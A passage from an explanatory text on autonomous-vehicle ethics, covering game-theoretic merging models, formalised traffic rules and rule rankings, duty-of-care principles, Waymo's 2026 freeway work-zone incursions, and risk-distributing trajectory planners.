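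### Comparing one person's payoff with another's

Suppose the driver in the lane is rushing to a hospital, so all of that driver's payoffs are ten times as large. The two equilibria stay the same, because each player's best response depends only on their own payoffs. However, an AV that uses SVO now weighs a gain of 3 for itself against a loss of 50 for the driver, and merges only if its SVO angle is below about 3.4 degrees. When an AV gives weight to other people's interests, the result depends on a common scale for comparing those interests, which ordinary equilibrium calculations don't need.

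Engineers can't get that scale from recorded driving alone. In the maximum-entropy method from the previous section, the size of an inferred reward depends on how consistently a person chooses. If engineers fitted a reward for each driver separately and used the results without rescaling them, an erratic driver's delay would count for less than a steady driver's, which is hard to justify in principle.

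Some models measure every outcome in seconds. This makes the arithmetic possible and gives each person's time equal weight, which is a defensible starting point. But using a single unit is still a moral choice, and a harder one when the formula must also express an injury in seconds.

### Several equilibria, and how bad the worst can be

The merge has one equilibrium that favours the AV and another that favours the driver, and the definition of an equilibrium gives no basis for choosing between them. Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues (2022), in *How Bad is Selfish Driving?*, explain that driving games typically have many quite different equilibria, and that most solution methods find only a local one. With some methods, the algorithm itself determines which equilibrium is chosen, so a detail of numerical optimisation may settle who goes first without anyone having considered who should.

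One way to judge how much the choice matters is the price of anarchy, which compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome:

$$\text{PoA} = \frac{\text{highest total cost at any Nash equilibrium}}{\text{lowest total cost of any outcome}}$$

For example, suppose the AV takes 10 seconds to reach the next bridge if it merges at once and 13 if it waits, while the driver takes 15 seconds if the AV merges and 10 if it waits. The total is 25 seconds in the equilibrium where the AV merges and 23 in the one where it waits. The lowest total of any outcome is 23, so the price of anarchy is 25/23, or about 1.09.

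Zanardi and colleagues derived upper limits on this ratio for urban driving. They modeled vehicles as competing for patches of road at particular moments, and gave each a cost for being close to others plus a personal cost for factors such as discomfort and slow progress. The limit depends on the weight given to closeness relative to the personal costs, and on how steeply a vehicle's cost rises as more vehicles crowd around it. When they trained simulated drivers by reinforcement learning, the equilibria were highly efficient, and the measured ratios stayed within the rather cautious theoretical limits. They point out that if the limit is low enough, each car can minimize its own cost without estimating how cooperative others are.

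When drivers choose routes selfishly, total travel time can be much longer than the minimum possible. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos's well-known result limits it to 4/3 of that minimum if all cars are of one type and delay rises linearly with traffic. *The Price of Anarchy for Transportation Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2017) shows that this limit disappears when ordinary cars share the roads with automated ones that can follow each other more closely. Any new limit depends on how much the automation can improve travel times.

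*Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2018) proves the point with two parallel roads, illustrated here with invented numbers. Ten human drivers and 90 AVs each have to choose a road. The top road always delays each vehicle by ten minutes. The bottom road delays each vehicle by one minute for every human-driven car on it, and AVs add no delay. If everyone takes the bottom road, each vehicle is delayed by ten minutes, for a total of 1,000 minutes, and no one can do better by switching. If the human drivers all took the top road and the AVs stayed on the bottom, the human drivers would still lose ten minutes each but the AVs would lose none, for a total of 100 minutes. The price of anarchy, which is the ratio of these totals, is 10, and it grows without limit as the number of AVs per human driver increases.

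The efficient solution sends every human driver down the slow road and gives the whole benefit to people in AVs. Nobody is worse off than in the selfish outcome, but the human drivers might reasonably ask for a share of the benefit. AV users can also be the ones who sacrifice. Sadigh reports simulations in which altruistic AVs, whose users accept longer routes, cut average travel time to a quarter of that in the worst selfish equilibrium. Total travel time does not show who gains or loses, so a low price of anarchy means that selfish driving wastes little time, but the loss may still be shared unfairly.

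### A car that always gives way

Other road users adapt to an AV that always waits when there is a conflict, even though waiting may seem the ethical choice. A driver in the lane who knows the AV will always wait does best by never making room. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) describes an earlier model in which pedestrians hesitate in front of a human driver, who might not stop, but cross boldly in front of an AV. Such a car could hardly move on a busy street, a situation roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

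Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, analysed the problem with a model called sequential chicken. In the ordinary game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. In the sequential version, a car and a pedestrian (or another car) approach a crossing point through a row of boxes. On each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to go slow, which covers one box, or fast, which covers two. The value of being $y$ and $x$ boxes away at turn $t$ is the equilibrium value of a small game over the four positions that could come next:

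$$V_t(y,x) = \underset{a,\,b\,\in\,\{1,2\}}{\text{Nash}}\; V_{t+1}(y-a,\; x-b)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of boxes the two players cover on that turn, and "Nash" stands for the players' expected payoffs at the small game's Nash equilibrium.

Solving the game backwards from the crossing point gives each player's probability of yielding at every distance. As the players approach, the probability of yielding on each turn rises towards one half. The cumulative chance that a player has yielded comes close to one but never reaches it. As soon as one player alone slows down, the other goes fast and passes first.

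The small remaining chance that one side won't yield gives the other a reason to yield. Fox and colleagues found that when the players can signal only through their positions, optimal play by both must include some probability of a collision. The merge also has a third equilibrium where a collision is possible, in which the AV merges about 1% of the time, the driver makes room about 97% of the time, and they crash in roughly three of every 10,000 encounters.

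Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested the sequential chicken model on a real vehicle. Each of 27 people crossed the vehicle's path 20 times while it used the model to choose its speed. For safety, the vehicle went no faster than 0.2 metres per second, the pedestrians had to take small steps, and a person on board could cut the motor. In the moments when the two were on course to collide, pedestrians became more likely to yield as they got closer, much as the model predicts. They eventually went first in 57% of these moments.

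The model fitted best when the pedestrian's penalty for a "crash" was only three seconds of lost time. Soni and Fox expect a value in the millions of seconds in real traffic, and had programmed the vehicle with 100. An AV that used the three-second penalty would accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash to save a third of a second. The crawling speed and the safety operator probably explain much of the difference, and the penalty may partly reflect the discomfort of a near miss. The experiment supports the shape of the yielding curve in a slow, staged crossing, but it is weak evidence of how bad people think a collision is.

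The model's treatment of unequal players is more troubling. Soni and Fox note that when a car faces a weaker pedestrian, the car becomes less likely to yield in equilibrium while the pedestrian's behaviour stays the same, so the car wins more often. That may well describe many streets, but programming an AV to behave this way would give priority to whoever has less to lose from a collision, whereas a duty of care towards vulnerable road users (people without a vehicle's protection, such as pedestrians and cyclists) favours those with more to lose.

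A milder threat would help. Fox and colleagues' suggestions included small water pistols mounted on the AV, and later work relies on the unease people feel when a vehicle comes too close. Either approach would remove most of the physical danger, but it would still make a pedestrian uncomfortable to save a passenger time, and someone has to decide how much time justifies the discomfort. Companies still have to respond to the practical problem, as Waymo has with the more assertive driving described in a later section.

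### Whether SVO already brings values in

Game-theoretic models that use SVO do include ethics to a considerable extent, because they make regard for others part of what the AV maximises. SVO represents this regard as a single angle, which is easier to inspect and argue about than hundreds of learned weights, and designers already use it to express moral aims. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) excludes competitive driving by restricting the angle to between 0 and 90 degrees, so that the AV will yield to a pedestrian when necessary to avoid danger.

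The designers, not the game, supply the reason for the restriction. The same is true when researchers look for the best angle between egoism and altruism. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that neither pure egoism nor pure altruism works best, and defines the optimal angle as the one with the most socially advantageous result. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes that result for a highway merge: the vehicles merge safely and smoothly, and together travel as far as possible. A computer can find the angle once that goal is fixed, but the goal itself needs to be justified, especially on a city street, where a pedestrian waiting at the kerb adds nothing to the distance that vehicles travel.

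More concern for others doesn't always help either. If the AV and the driver in the lane are both at 90 degrees, the driver slows to make room for the AV, but the AV waits for the driver, so slowing down achieves nothing. Calderone and Oishi show mathematically that in some simple games, changing the players' angles can push their equilibrium actions towards infinity. An angle that works well in one situation may therefore produce strange behavior in another.

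The SVO formula also has only one term for "the other". On the narrow road, the AV has to consider a cyclist and perhaps an oncoming driver, and the angle doesn't determine how to weigh those two against each other. Planners that distribute risk, covered later, address this directly. The formula also doesn't account for equality. Schwarting and colleagues cite psychological findings that prosocial people try to reduce differences between their own outcomes and other people's, yet at 45 degrees, delaying both players by three seconds scores the same as delaying one of them by six.

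The merge calculation also leaves out who had the right of way. The AV merges at 20 degrees and waits at 40, and neither result depends on the other driver already being in the lane. A designer could subtract a few points for ignoring priority, but the AV would still cut in if doing so saved enough time.

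## Ranked rules and traffic law

Traffic law gives priority in a merge to the driver already in the lane, so several frameworks start from rules instead of payoffs. Engineers write each traffic rule as a condition that software can check, then decide which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

### Turning a traffic rule into a formula

A formal rule has a scope, a formula and usually a measure of violation. For a speed limit, the scope is any road with a posted limit. The formula requires the car's speed $v$ to stay at or below the limit $v_{max}$ at every moment $t$, and the measure records how badly the car broke it:

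$$v(t) \le v_{max}(t) \;\text{ for all } t, \qquad r = \int \max\big(0,\; v(t) - v_{max}(t)\big)\,dt$$

This measure $r$ is the number of metres the car gained by speeding. A car that exceeds the limit by 5 km/h for ten seconds gains about 14 metres, and so does one that exceeds it by 20 km/h for 2.5 seconds. If the designer squares the excess speed first, the short burst counts four times as much as the long one. A planner that can't satisfy every rule needs a measure to distinguish small breaches from large ones, but the law doesn't specify which measure is right.

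Rules about the order of events need temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always" and "eventually". A stop-sign rule might require that the car's speed eventually reaches zero within a metre of the line, before the car enters the junction. Tesla's rolling stop fails that condition because the car's speed never reaches zero.

Two competent teams can translate the same traffic law into different formal rules. The AV developer Motional and Kontrol, which makes software for checking vehicles against traffic law, tested this in a study published in 2022. Their teams separately translated two Nevada rules, one about yielding at junctions and one about turn signals, using the same template of intent, scope and formula.

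The yielding rule requires a driver to give way to a vehicle that has entered the junction from a different road, but it doesn't define yielding. A strict version treats the whole junction as the conflict area, so the AV may not enter until the other car has left. A lenient version counts only the patch of road where the two paths overlap. Either version may require predicting where the other car will go, and developers have no standard method for that. The same trajectory can therefore violate the rule under one formula and comply with it under another.

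Kontrol and Motional formalized the turn-signal rule differently, even though it specifies distances. Drivers must signal for at least the last 100 feet before a turn in a business or residential district, and for at least 300 feet elsewhere. Kontrol followed the text and set no maximum distance, assuming another section of the code would cover it. Motional followed the rule's purpose and added a maximum from other sources. This approach generally made Motional's formal rules broader and stricter. Intended use also affected how the rules were written, since Kontrol's software checks a car while it drives and may have access to only a piece of the trajectory too short to contain both the first blink and the turn.

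Both teams also had to handle defects in the rule. A car that joins a street 80 feet before its next turn can't signal for 100 feet. Another Nevada rule limits a car to 200 feet in a centre turn lane before it turns left. On one reading, a driver outside town can't obey both that rule and the 300-foot rule.

Two teams and two rules are too few to show how often such differences arise, and the companies had different products in mind. The study does show that "follow the traffic law" is an incomplete specification, even for indicator use.

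### Four ways to combine rules

Once the rules are formal, engineers have to combine them with each other and with aims such as progress and comfort. Sarah Thornton and colleagues (2017) proposed making that choice on ethical grounds. A duty becomes a hard constraint, and an aim that the car may trade off becomes a cost. For a trajectory $x$, the planner solves

$$\min_x \sum_j w_j C_j(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(x) \le 0 \;\text{ for every duty } i$$

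Each $C_j$ is a cost with weight $w_j$, and $g_i(x)$ is positive when the trajectory breaches duty $i$. A gain in comfort, however large, cannot justify a breach. But if every available trajectory breaches some duty, the problem has no solution. Designers can soften the constraints by penalizing breaches instead of forbidding them, as Gerdes and Thornton did for lane boundaries, but the size of each penalty then determines which duty the vehicle breaches.

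Lexicographic control always produces an answer. The planner keeps the trajectories that violate the top rule least, then from those keeps the ones that violate the next rule least, and so on down the list:

$$X_i = \Big\{x \in X_{i-1} : r_i(x) = \min_{x' \in X_{i-1}} r_i(x')\Big\}$$

$X_0$ is the set of all candidates and $r_i$ is the violation of the rule ranked $i$-th. A lower rule affects the choice only between trajectories that tie on every higher one. Exact ties are rare if the measures are continuous. If the probability of a collision ranks first, a plan with a risk of two in a billion loses to one with a risk of one in a billion, however long the safer plan takes. Designers can treat near-equal scores as ties, but they must then decide how much extra risk to ignore, which is close to the question the ranking was meant to avoid.

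A complete ranking also forces designers to order rules that they may have no view about. Andrea Censi and colleagues, working on self-driving cars at nuTonomy, introduced Rulebooks in 2019 to relax this. A Rulebook is a set of rules with a partial ranking, so some pairs of rules have no order between them. Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that $x$ violates less:

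$$x \preceq y \iff \forall r:\; r(x) > r(y) \Rightarrow \exists\, r' \succ r:\; r'(x) < r'(y)$$

Here $r' \succ r$ means that $r'$ outranks $r$. If neither of two rules outranks the other, and each of two trajectories does better on a different rule, the Rulebook may leave the trajectories incomparable. Engineers can add rankings later without reversing any of the Rulebook's existing strict preferences. A regulator could therefore fix the order of the highest-priority rules and let manufacturers rank the rest.

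Traffic codes already rank some rules above others. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) cites the Uniform Vehicle Code, the model for American state codes. The code forbids stopping in a crosswalk except when necessary to avoid conflict with other traffic. It also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists "notwithstanding" its other provisions, which in effect ranks that duty above the rest. However, much of the code does not state which rules take priority.

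Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, relies on distances. The aim is that an AV should never cause a crash, and that nobody would crash if every road user followed the same rules. For one car behind another, the minimum gap is

$$d_{min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right]_+$$

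The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The formula assumes the worst plausible sequence, in which the front car brakes at its hardest rate $b_f$ while the rear car accelerates at $a$ for its whole response time $\rho$, then brakes at the gentler rate $b_r$. A negative bracket counts as zero. When a gap becomes too small, the car must respond in a prescribed way, typically by braking at $b_r$ or harder. It must also avoid a crash that someone else is causing, provided this doesn't violate the required distance to a third party.

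Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, with a response time of half a second, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking rates of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The minimum RSS gap is then about 23 metres. If the designer assumes that the rear car will brake at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks to about 14 metres. The safety guarantee holds only if the assumed rates are correct, and longer gaps slow city traffic. D'Amato and colleagues add that RSS distances are considerably larger than the legal duty of care requires, and that a distance set too conservatively could rule out an evasive manoeuvre the car needs.

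### The stopped cyclist

A cyclist has stopped in the middle of the lane to fix a chain. The lane has a double yellow line on its left, which drivers in the United States generally may not cross to overtake. The AV can't get past without crossing it, and the other side of the road is empty.

Under a strict ranking of safety, then law, then progress, the AV waits, whether the cyclist needs ten seconds or an hour. Waiting breaks no traffic rule and crossing the line breaks one, so the planner never compares the two on progress. Ranking progress above law is no better, because the AV would then cross the line to save a single second. If a Rulebook sets no order between the line rule and progress, waiting and crossing are incomparable, and the planner needs another way to choose between them. RSS determines how far back the AV should begin to brake and how much room to leave if it passes, but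 not whether a delay justifies crossing the line.

A planner that minimizes a weighted sum of penalties can cross, but it is hard to choose weights that make it cross only when it should. Suppose the penalty is 12 points for crossing and 2 points for each second of delay, and the planner looks ten seconds ahead. Waiting would add 20 points, so the AV crosses at once, perhaps while the cyclist is already getting back on. If the delay penalty is 1 point per second, waiting adds only 10 points, and the AV never crosses, because each new plan counts only the next ten seconds. To wait for a while and then cross, as a patient driver would, the planner must keep track of how long it has already waited.

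Adding the penalties together can also lead the AV to accept danger to avoid delay. Suppose the cyclist is just before the crest of a hill, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that an oncoming car appears and hits the AV, and that crash carries a penalty of 5,000 points. The risk adds 5 points to the penalty for crossing now, bringing it to 17 points, compared with 20 for waiting. The AV therefore takes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a head-on collision to save ten seconds. A higher crash penalty would prevent this decision, but it would also have to be high enough for every other hill.

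An exception written into the ranked rule could let the AV cross into the oncoming lane when the obstruction has stopped and that lane is clear. This works for the cyclist, but only if somebody has anticipated the case and defined "stopped" and "clear".

The AV supplier Aptiv's *reaching safety at scale may involve some rule breaking* takes a permissive view. It gives the example of a double-parked truck that an AV may have to cross solid lane markings to pass, and treats such detours as "common practice" that overrides the formal rule. This again raises the question of which common practices AVs should imitate, since rolling through stop signs is also common practice.

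### A duty-of-care answer

D'Amato and colleagues, whose group includes Gerdes, look for the answer in the law itself. They treat traffic law as a social contract that consists of the written code together with court decisions and the general duty of care that drivers owe each other. From this they derive four principles:

- Principle 0 requires the AV to keep a strict duty of care to each road user. It may not breach the duty owed to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
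- Principle 1 lets it set aside a provision of the code to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, if no lawful manoeuvre would do, obeying the code would cause greater harm, and breaking it would not breach the duty to anyone else.
- Principle 2A requires it to obey explicit rules in all other cases.
- Principle 2B covers rules that call for judgement. The AV should interpret them so as to keep itself or other traffic moving, as long as this creates no unreasonable risk.

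The exception in Principle 1 follows the necessity defence, under which a court can excuse someone who broke the law to prevent a greater and imminent harm. In one California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that no citizen has to bleed to death to obey the Vehicle Code.

To implement the principles, the planner surrounds the car with three zones. The outermost is for ride comfort. Inside it, the duty-of-care envelope marks the smallest distance to another road user that satisfies the duty, given the speed, the road surface and who that person is. The collision envelope is at or just beyond the bodywork. When the planner predicts a collision, it works through an order of preference:

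1. Avoid the collision, obey the code, and keep everyone outside the duty-of-care envelope.
2. If that is impossible, allow only the person or object already on a collision course inside the envelope.
3. If that also fails, break the code, but bring nobody else inside the envelope and finish the manoeuvre lawfully or in a safe state.
4. If a collision is unavoidable, brake and steer as hard as possible to soften it, still keeping everyone else outside the envelope.

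Suppose a pedestrian steps out suddenly on the road with the double yellow line, too close for braking alone to help. If the other lane is empty, the AV swerves across the line. If a car is coming, the AV stays in its lane and brakes, even though it will hit the pedestrian. (A later section deals with such choices between harms.)

Principle 1 doesn't apply to the stopped cyclist, because the AV can stop and no collision is imminent. Whether the AV may pass depends on the wording of the local traffic code. D'Amato and colleagues discuss a code that forbids crossing into the opposing lane except to avoid a hazard or obstruction. Under Principle 2B, the AV may treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and go around it when this is reasonably safe. A cyclist who has stopped in the lane fits the same wording. If the code has no such exception, the AV must wait under Principle 2A, and the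 developer should raise the problem with the regulator.

Waiting an hour behind a cyclist would be absurd, and D'Amato and colleagues accept that strict compliance can reduce mobility. They argue that when AVs obey the traffic code, elected lawmakers can control how they drive by changing the code. This is a good reason to prefer their approach to Aptiv's where a rule is merely inconvenient, but it is less persuasive where lawmakers wrote the rule assuming that drivers would quietly ignore it when obeying it would be absurd.

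The courts can help a little. A Texas court held that leaving the lane is not an offence when it is prudent in order to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. But the ruling is binding only in Texas, and few traffic disputes are appealed.

D'Amato and colleagues also claim that the principles are straightforward to derive and implement, and need no "endless philosophical debate". The order of preference is clear enough to program, but the principles don't specify the size of the duty-of-care envelope or the level at which a risk becomes unreasonable. Much of the moral disagreement is about how wide the envelope should be. On a narrow road, a car may have room to pass the cyclist if the envelope is one metre wide, but not if it is 1.5 metres wide.

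### Planning for conflicts in advance

Developers can at least decide beforehand who should handle conflicts that have no good answer on the road. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes value-aligned operational design domains. These specify which goals the vehicle may sacrifice on its own authority and when it must hand the decision to someone else, in addition to the usual limits on roads and weather.

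Each domain has a ranking of goals, which may be partial, and conditions for entering, staying in and leaving the domain. The conditions include confidence levels, and the exit conditions also specify who takes over. In Rakow and colleagues' example, a car on a highway may trade off emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow, with none ranked above the others. It can enter this domain only if it doesn't plan to leave the highway within 60 seconds. To stay, it must be in normal traffic and have no plan to exit within 30 seconds. The driver has accepted up to 20% more travel time. If the car is 85% confident that the trip will exceed that limit, it asks the driver what to do. If it is 70% confident that it must leave the highway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

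For the stopped cyclist, such a domain might let the AV wait for a minute and then ask a remote operator what to do, explaining which goals conflict. The AV would also work out the last moment at which an answer could still be useful, and prepare a fallback manoeuvre in case none came.

Developers can remove some conflicts. Rakow and colleagues describe a car that passes cyclists lawfully but close enough to frighten them, and doesn't detect their discomfort. Its designers might remove the conflict just by improving its sensing, disabling close passes, or giving travel time a lower priority.

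The proposal is conceptual, and Rakow and colleagues report no test of it. They also don't specify how often a car may disregard a value and still count as aligned with it. A remote operator who is handed the decision still needs some standard for whether the AV should cross the line, and has less time to develop one than the engineers had.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

US regulators were drafting performance standards for AVs when Tsipursky argued, in the opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2 November 2026), that the tests should include exceptional situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through against the signal. Manufacturers would have to show what the vehicle does when emergency directions conflict with ordinary rules, and what powers a remote operator has.

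Three days later, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. On 6 November, another Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, a manoeuvre in which officers drive ahead of traffic to slow or stop it. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that footage showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

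Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), a department spokesperson cited "recurring incursions" into zones where construction workers were present. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It also temporarily restricted its freeway driving in other states but continued its service on city streets.

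KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that Waymo had already been under restrictions and had made corrections after similar incidents on 18 May. Potter adds that the company described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones in a June federal recall filing, and resumed freeway rides later in the year. Chen (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, reported another recall after the November ban.

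The statements Waymo and the department gave reporters do not establish why the cars drove in. It seems more likely that a rule about closed lanes was not applied than that it was ranked too low, since any sensible ranking would put staying out of a work zone far above saving time. Such a rule takes effect only once the software has classified the lane as closed. If the software misreads the cones and signs, the planner can satisfy every rule it is applying while driving towards the workers. Waymo has described a separate layer in its cars that checks each trajectory against traffic law, but these cars still entered the closure.

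The traffic break may have been even harder. A human driver usually realises that a patrol car weaving across the lanes is deliberately holding traffic back, but a planner that detects only a slow vehicle with open road beside it can classify overtaking as lawful and quick. Engineers can, and probably should, write a rule for traffic breaks, but the car can apply it only if it recognises that one is under way.

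Value-aligned domains have the same weakness. The highway example requires "normal traffic" and a certain level of confidence in that judgement. If a car misclassifies a closed road as a normal one, nothing triggers it to leave the domain or ask for help.

This is consistent with Waymo's good average safety. Tsipursky himself cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes for Waymo's robotaxis than for human drivers. But an average over ordinary driving contains little information about rare situations, including those in which a road worker behind the cones reasonably expects protection. The department removed freeways from the vehicles' operational design domain until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Potter reports that the vehicles must reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and respond to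 them appropriately.

### Whether formal rules harden the road

Drivers depart from traffic rules in ways that most people accept, such as edging over a line to give a cyclist room or waving someone through out of turn. Engineers who formalise a rule have to decide in advance how far a car may depart from it, and the same limit then applies to every car in the fleet. A company therefore sets in software what used to be a custom that varied from street to street and that neighbours could slowly change.

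This objection applies to hard constraints and, in part, to ranked rules. A ranking can include exceptions, but only those that someone foresaw. The objection also applies to learned driving policies, since they usually run within their own hard limits.

Present driving customs favour drivers over pedestrians. Many traffic laws require far more deference to pedestrians than drivers show in practice. Drivers must generally yield at a crosswalk, for instance, but many don't. An AV that followed the law as written would yield every time, which would benefit pedestrians who now wait at the kerb while cars ignore the crosswalk. Pedestrians who could rely on AVs to yield would also cross with more confidence. Cities could even require more deferential driving in areas with many people on foot.

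The law doesn't always favour the pedestrian, though. In the 1920s, American motoring interests promoted the idea of the "jaywalker", and many states later adopted rules that gave most of the roadway to vehicles. Software that followed those rules exactly would preserve that advantage for vehicles. So the reply holds for crosswalks but is much weaker for people crossing mid-block.

Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* raises the opposite worry, that people will take advantage of cautious AVs. It predicts that pedestrians will cross wherever they like, cyclists will stop checking before they merge, and delivery drivers will double-park in front of robotaxis, until the small delays add up across the city. It is plausible that people will take advantage, and this matches what game-theoretic models imply about a car that always gives way, but the citywide effect is a forecast without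 data. The newsletter also counts passengers' delay as the loss, although many residents would choose a street they can cross freely.

Whoever writes the formal rules will therefore settle part of this dispute. Companies have an advantage because they know what their vehicles can do, and a cycling group usually can't challenge them on it. A later section covers which public bodies should have the authority to write the rules.

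Ranked rules are better than imitation for deciding which human conduct to copy, because rules made in public replace the habits of whoever happened to be driving. They also give the cyclist a justification she can look up and contest. When rules conflict, the ranking works if someone foresaw the conflict and the car recognises it. Ranked rules help least with weighing people against each other. On the bend where a close pass endangers the cyclist and a wide pass endangers the people in an oncoming car, both manoeuvres might keep every required distance, and the rules would then give no reason to prefer either distribution of the risk.

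## Distributing risk among road users

In 2016, the transportation researcher Noah Goodall argued that the public debate about AV ethics had focused on the wrong examples. News stories mostly described a car that must either hit a child or crash into a tunnel entrance and kill its occupant. This dilemma has only two options, each with a certain outcome. A real car could also swerve part of the way in case the child moves, and both its detections and its predictions would be uncertain. Most drivers can't remember facing such a dilemma, so critics can easily dismiss the whole subject along with the thought experiment.

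Goodall proposed risk management instead. For each manoeuvre, an engineer lists what could happen, multiplies the probability of each outcome by how bad it would be, and adds up the results. A Google patent from 2015 applies this to a car waiting behind a truck that blocks its view of the traffic light. Moving into the next lane would show whether the light is green, but there is a small chance that the sensors have missed a car in the blind spot. The software weighs the value of seeing the light against the expected harm from a crash.

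Unlike ranked rules, risk management can put time and safety on one scale. In 2015, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $9.4 million and an hour of a traveller's time at $13.30. Five minutes behind the slow cyclist would cost the passenger about $1.11, equivalent to a one-in-8.5-million chance of a death. On those figures, the AV should pass if passing adds less risk than that. Risk management also avoids an odd result that rankings can produce. A car that ranks avoiding collisions with other vehicles above almost everything else might speed up for a 1% chance of avoiding one, even if braking would lead to a certain but much gentler crash.

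Goodall saw drawbacks too. Another Google patent describes a self-driving car in the middle lane of a freeway, with a truck on its left and a small car on its right. To minimise total harm, the self-driving car moves away from the truck and closer to the small car. Over millions of miles, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, and none of them would have agreed to the change. If the owners of small cars tend to be poorer, the extra crashes will fall mostly on poorer people.

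Officials use a monetary value for preventing a death to decide which safety improvements are worth funding. Using that value to weigh an autonomous vehicle's travel time against safety raises a problem, because the person who benefits may not be the one at risk. On a narrow road, for example, the passenger might gain five minutes while a cyclist bears the danger. A planner that manages risk therefore needs to account for who bears it as well as how much there is.

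### A planner built around risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, present a planner that tries to do this. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2023. The team, from the Technical University of Munich, believes it is the first such algorithm to follow the recommendations of an EU expert group on AV ethics. The planner works in four steps:

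1. It generates many candidate trajectories and estimates the risk that each one creates for every road user nearby.
2. It sorts the candidates into four levels: valid, too risky, on course for a collision, and physically impossible.
3. It takes the best level that contains any candidates and scores those candidates with a cost function.
4. It follows the one with the lowest score for a single time step, then starts again.

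The first step involves the most estimation. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), explains it in detail. The candidate trajectories differ in speed and sideways position and cover the next two seconds. A neural network forecasts the most likely path of each road user, with a bell curve of uncertainty around every future position. The collision probability $p$ is roughly the part of that curve overlapping the space the AV plans to occupy at the same moment. Because the bell curve ignores kerbs and walls, it puts some probability in places no vehicle could reach, and Geisslinger notes that this makes the estimated collision probability too low. The estimate also leaves out errors in detecting and locating road users.

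Harm depends mostly on how suddenly a collision changes a person's speed. For a collision between road users A and B, the change for A is

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B\,v_{rel}}{m_A+m_B},\qquad v_{rel}=\sqrt{v_B^2-2v_Bv_A\cos\alpha+v_A^2}$$

where $m$ stands for mass, $v$ for speed, $v_{rel}$ for the speed of one relative to the other and $\alpha$ for the angle between their directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 30 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist riding at 5 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. The cyclist's speed changes by about 24 km/h and the car's by just over 1 km/h. The planner converts this change into a harm score between 0 and 1:

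$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{area}}}$$

The team fitted the coefficients to US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and people without protection. The term $c_{area}$ depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. $H$ is the probability of an injury at level 3 or above on a standard medical scale, so the score doesn't distinguish a serious injury from a fatal one. The researchers chose not to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, and they left out age, gender and property damage.

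They also had to correct a bias in the records. A crash on the driver's side looked worse than the same crash on the passenger side, but only because the front passenger seat is often empty. They made the model symmetrical, so that a passenger counts as much as a driver.

A road user's risk from a candidate trajectory $u$ is the highest value that probability times harm reaches at any moment in the plan:

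$$R_i(u) = \max_t\; p_i(u,t)\,H_i(u,t)$$

The AV can't tell how many people are in another vehicle, so it counts a full minibus as one road user, like a car with only a driver in it.

### A limit on acceptable risk

The second step applies a maximum acceptable risk, $R_{max}$. If $U$ is the set of all feasible candidates, the planner keeps

$$U_V = \begin{cases}\{u\in U : R(u)\le R_{max}\} & \text{if any candidate meets the limit}\\ U & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

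The limit applies to everyone's risk. Since the AV might collide with any of several road users, the planner combines the AV occupants' risks from each possible collision into one figure, $1-\prod_i(1-R_i)$. If at least one candidate trajectory stays within the limit, the cost function adds up risk, progress and comfort. If none does, the planner minimises only the risk term.

Geisslinger tested the limit by simulating an AV behind a slow scooter on a rural road with oncoming trucks. Without a limit, the AV overtook, because the cost function allowed it to take more risk the further its speed fell below the target. This resembles the example in the previous section, where adding penalties together led an AV to overtake near the crest of a hill. With a limit of one in ten million, the AV stayed behind the scooter without needing a specific rule about overtaking scooters.

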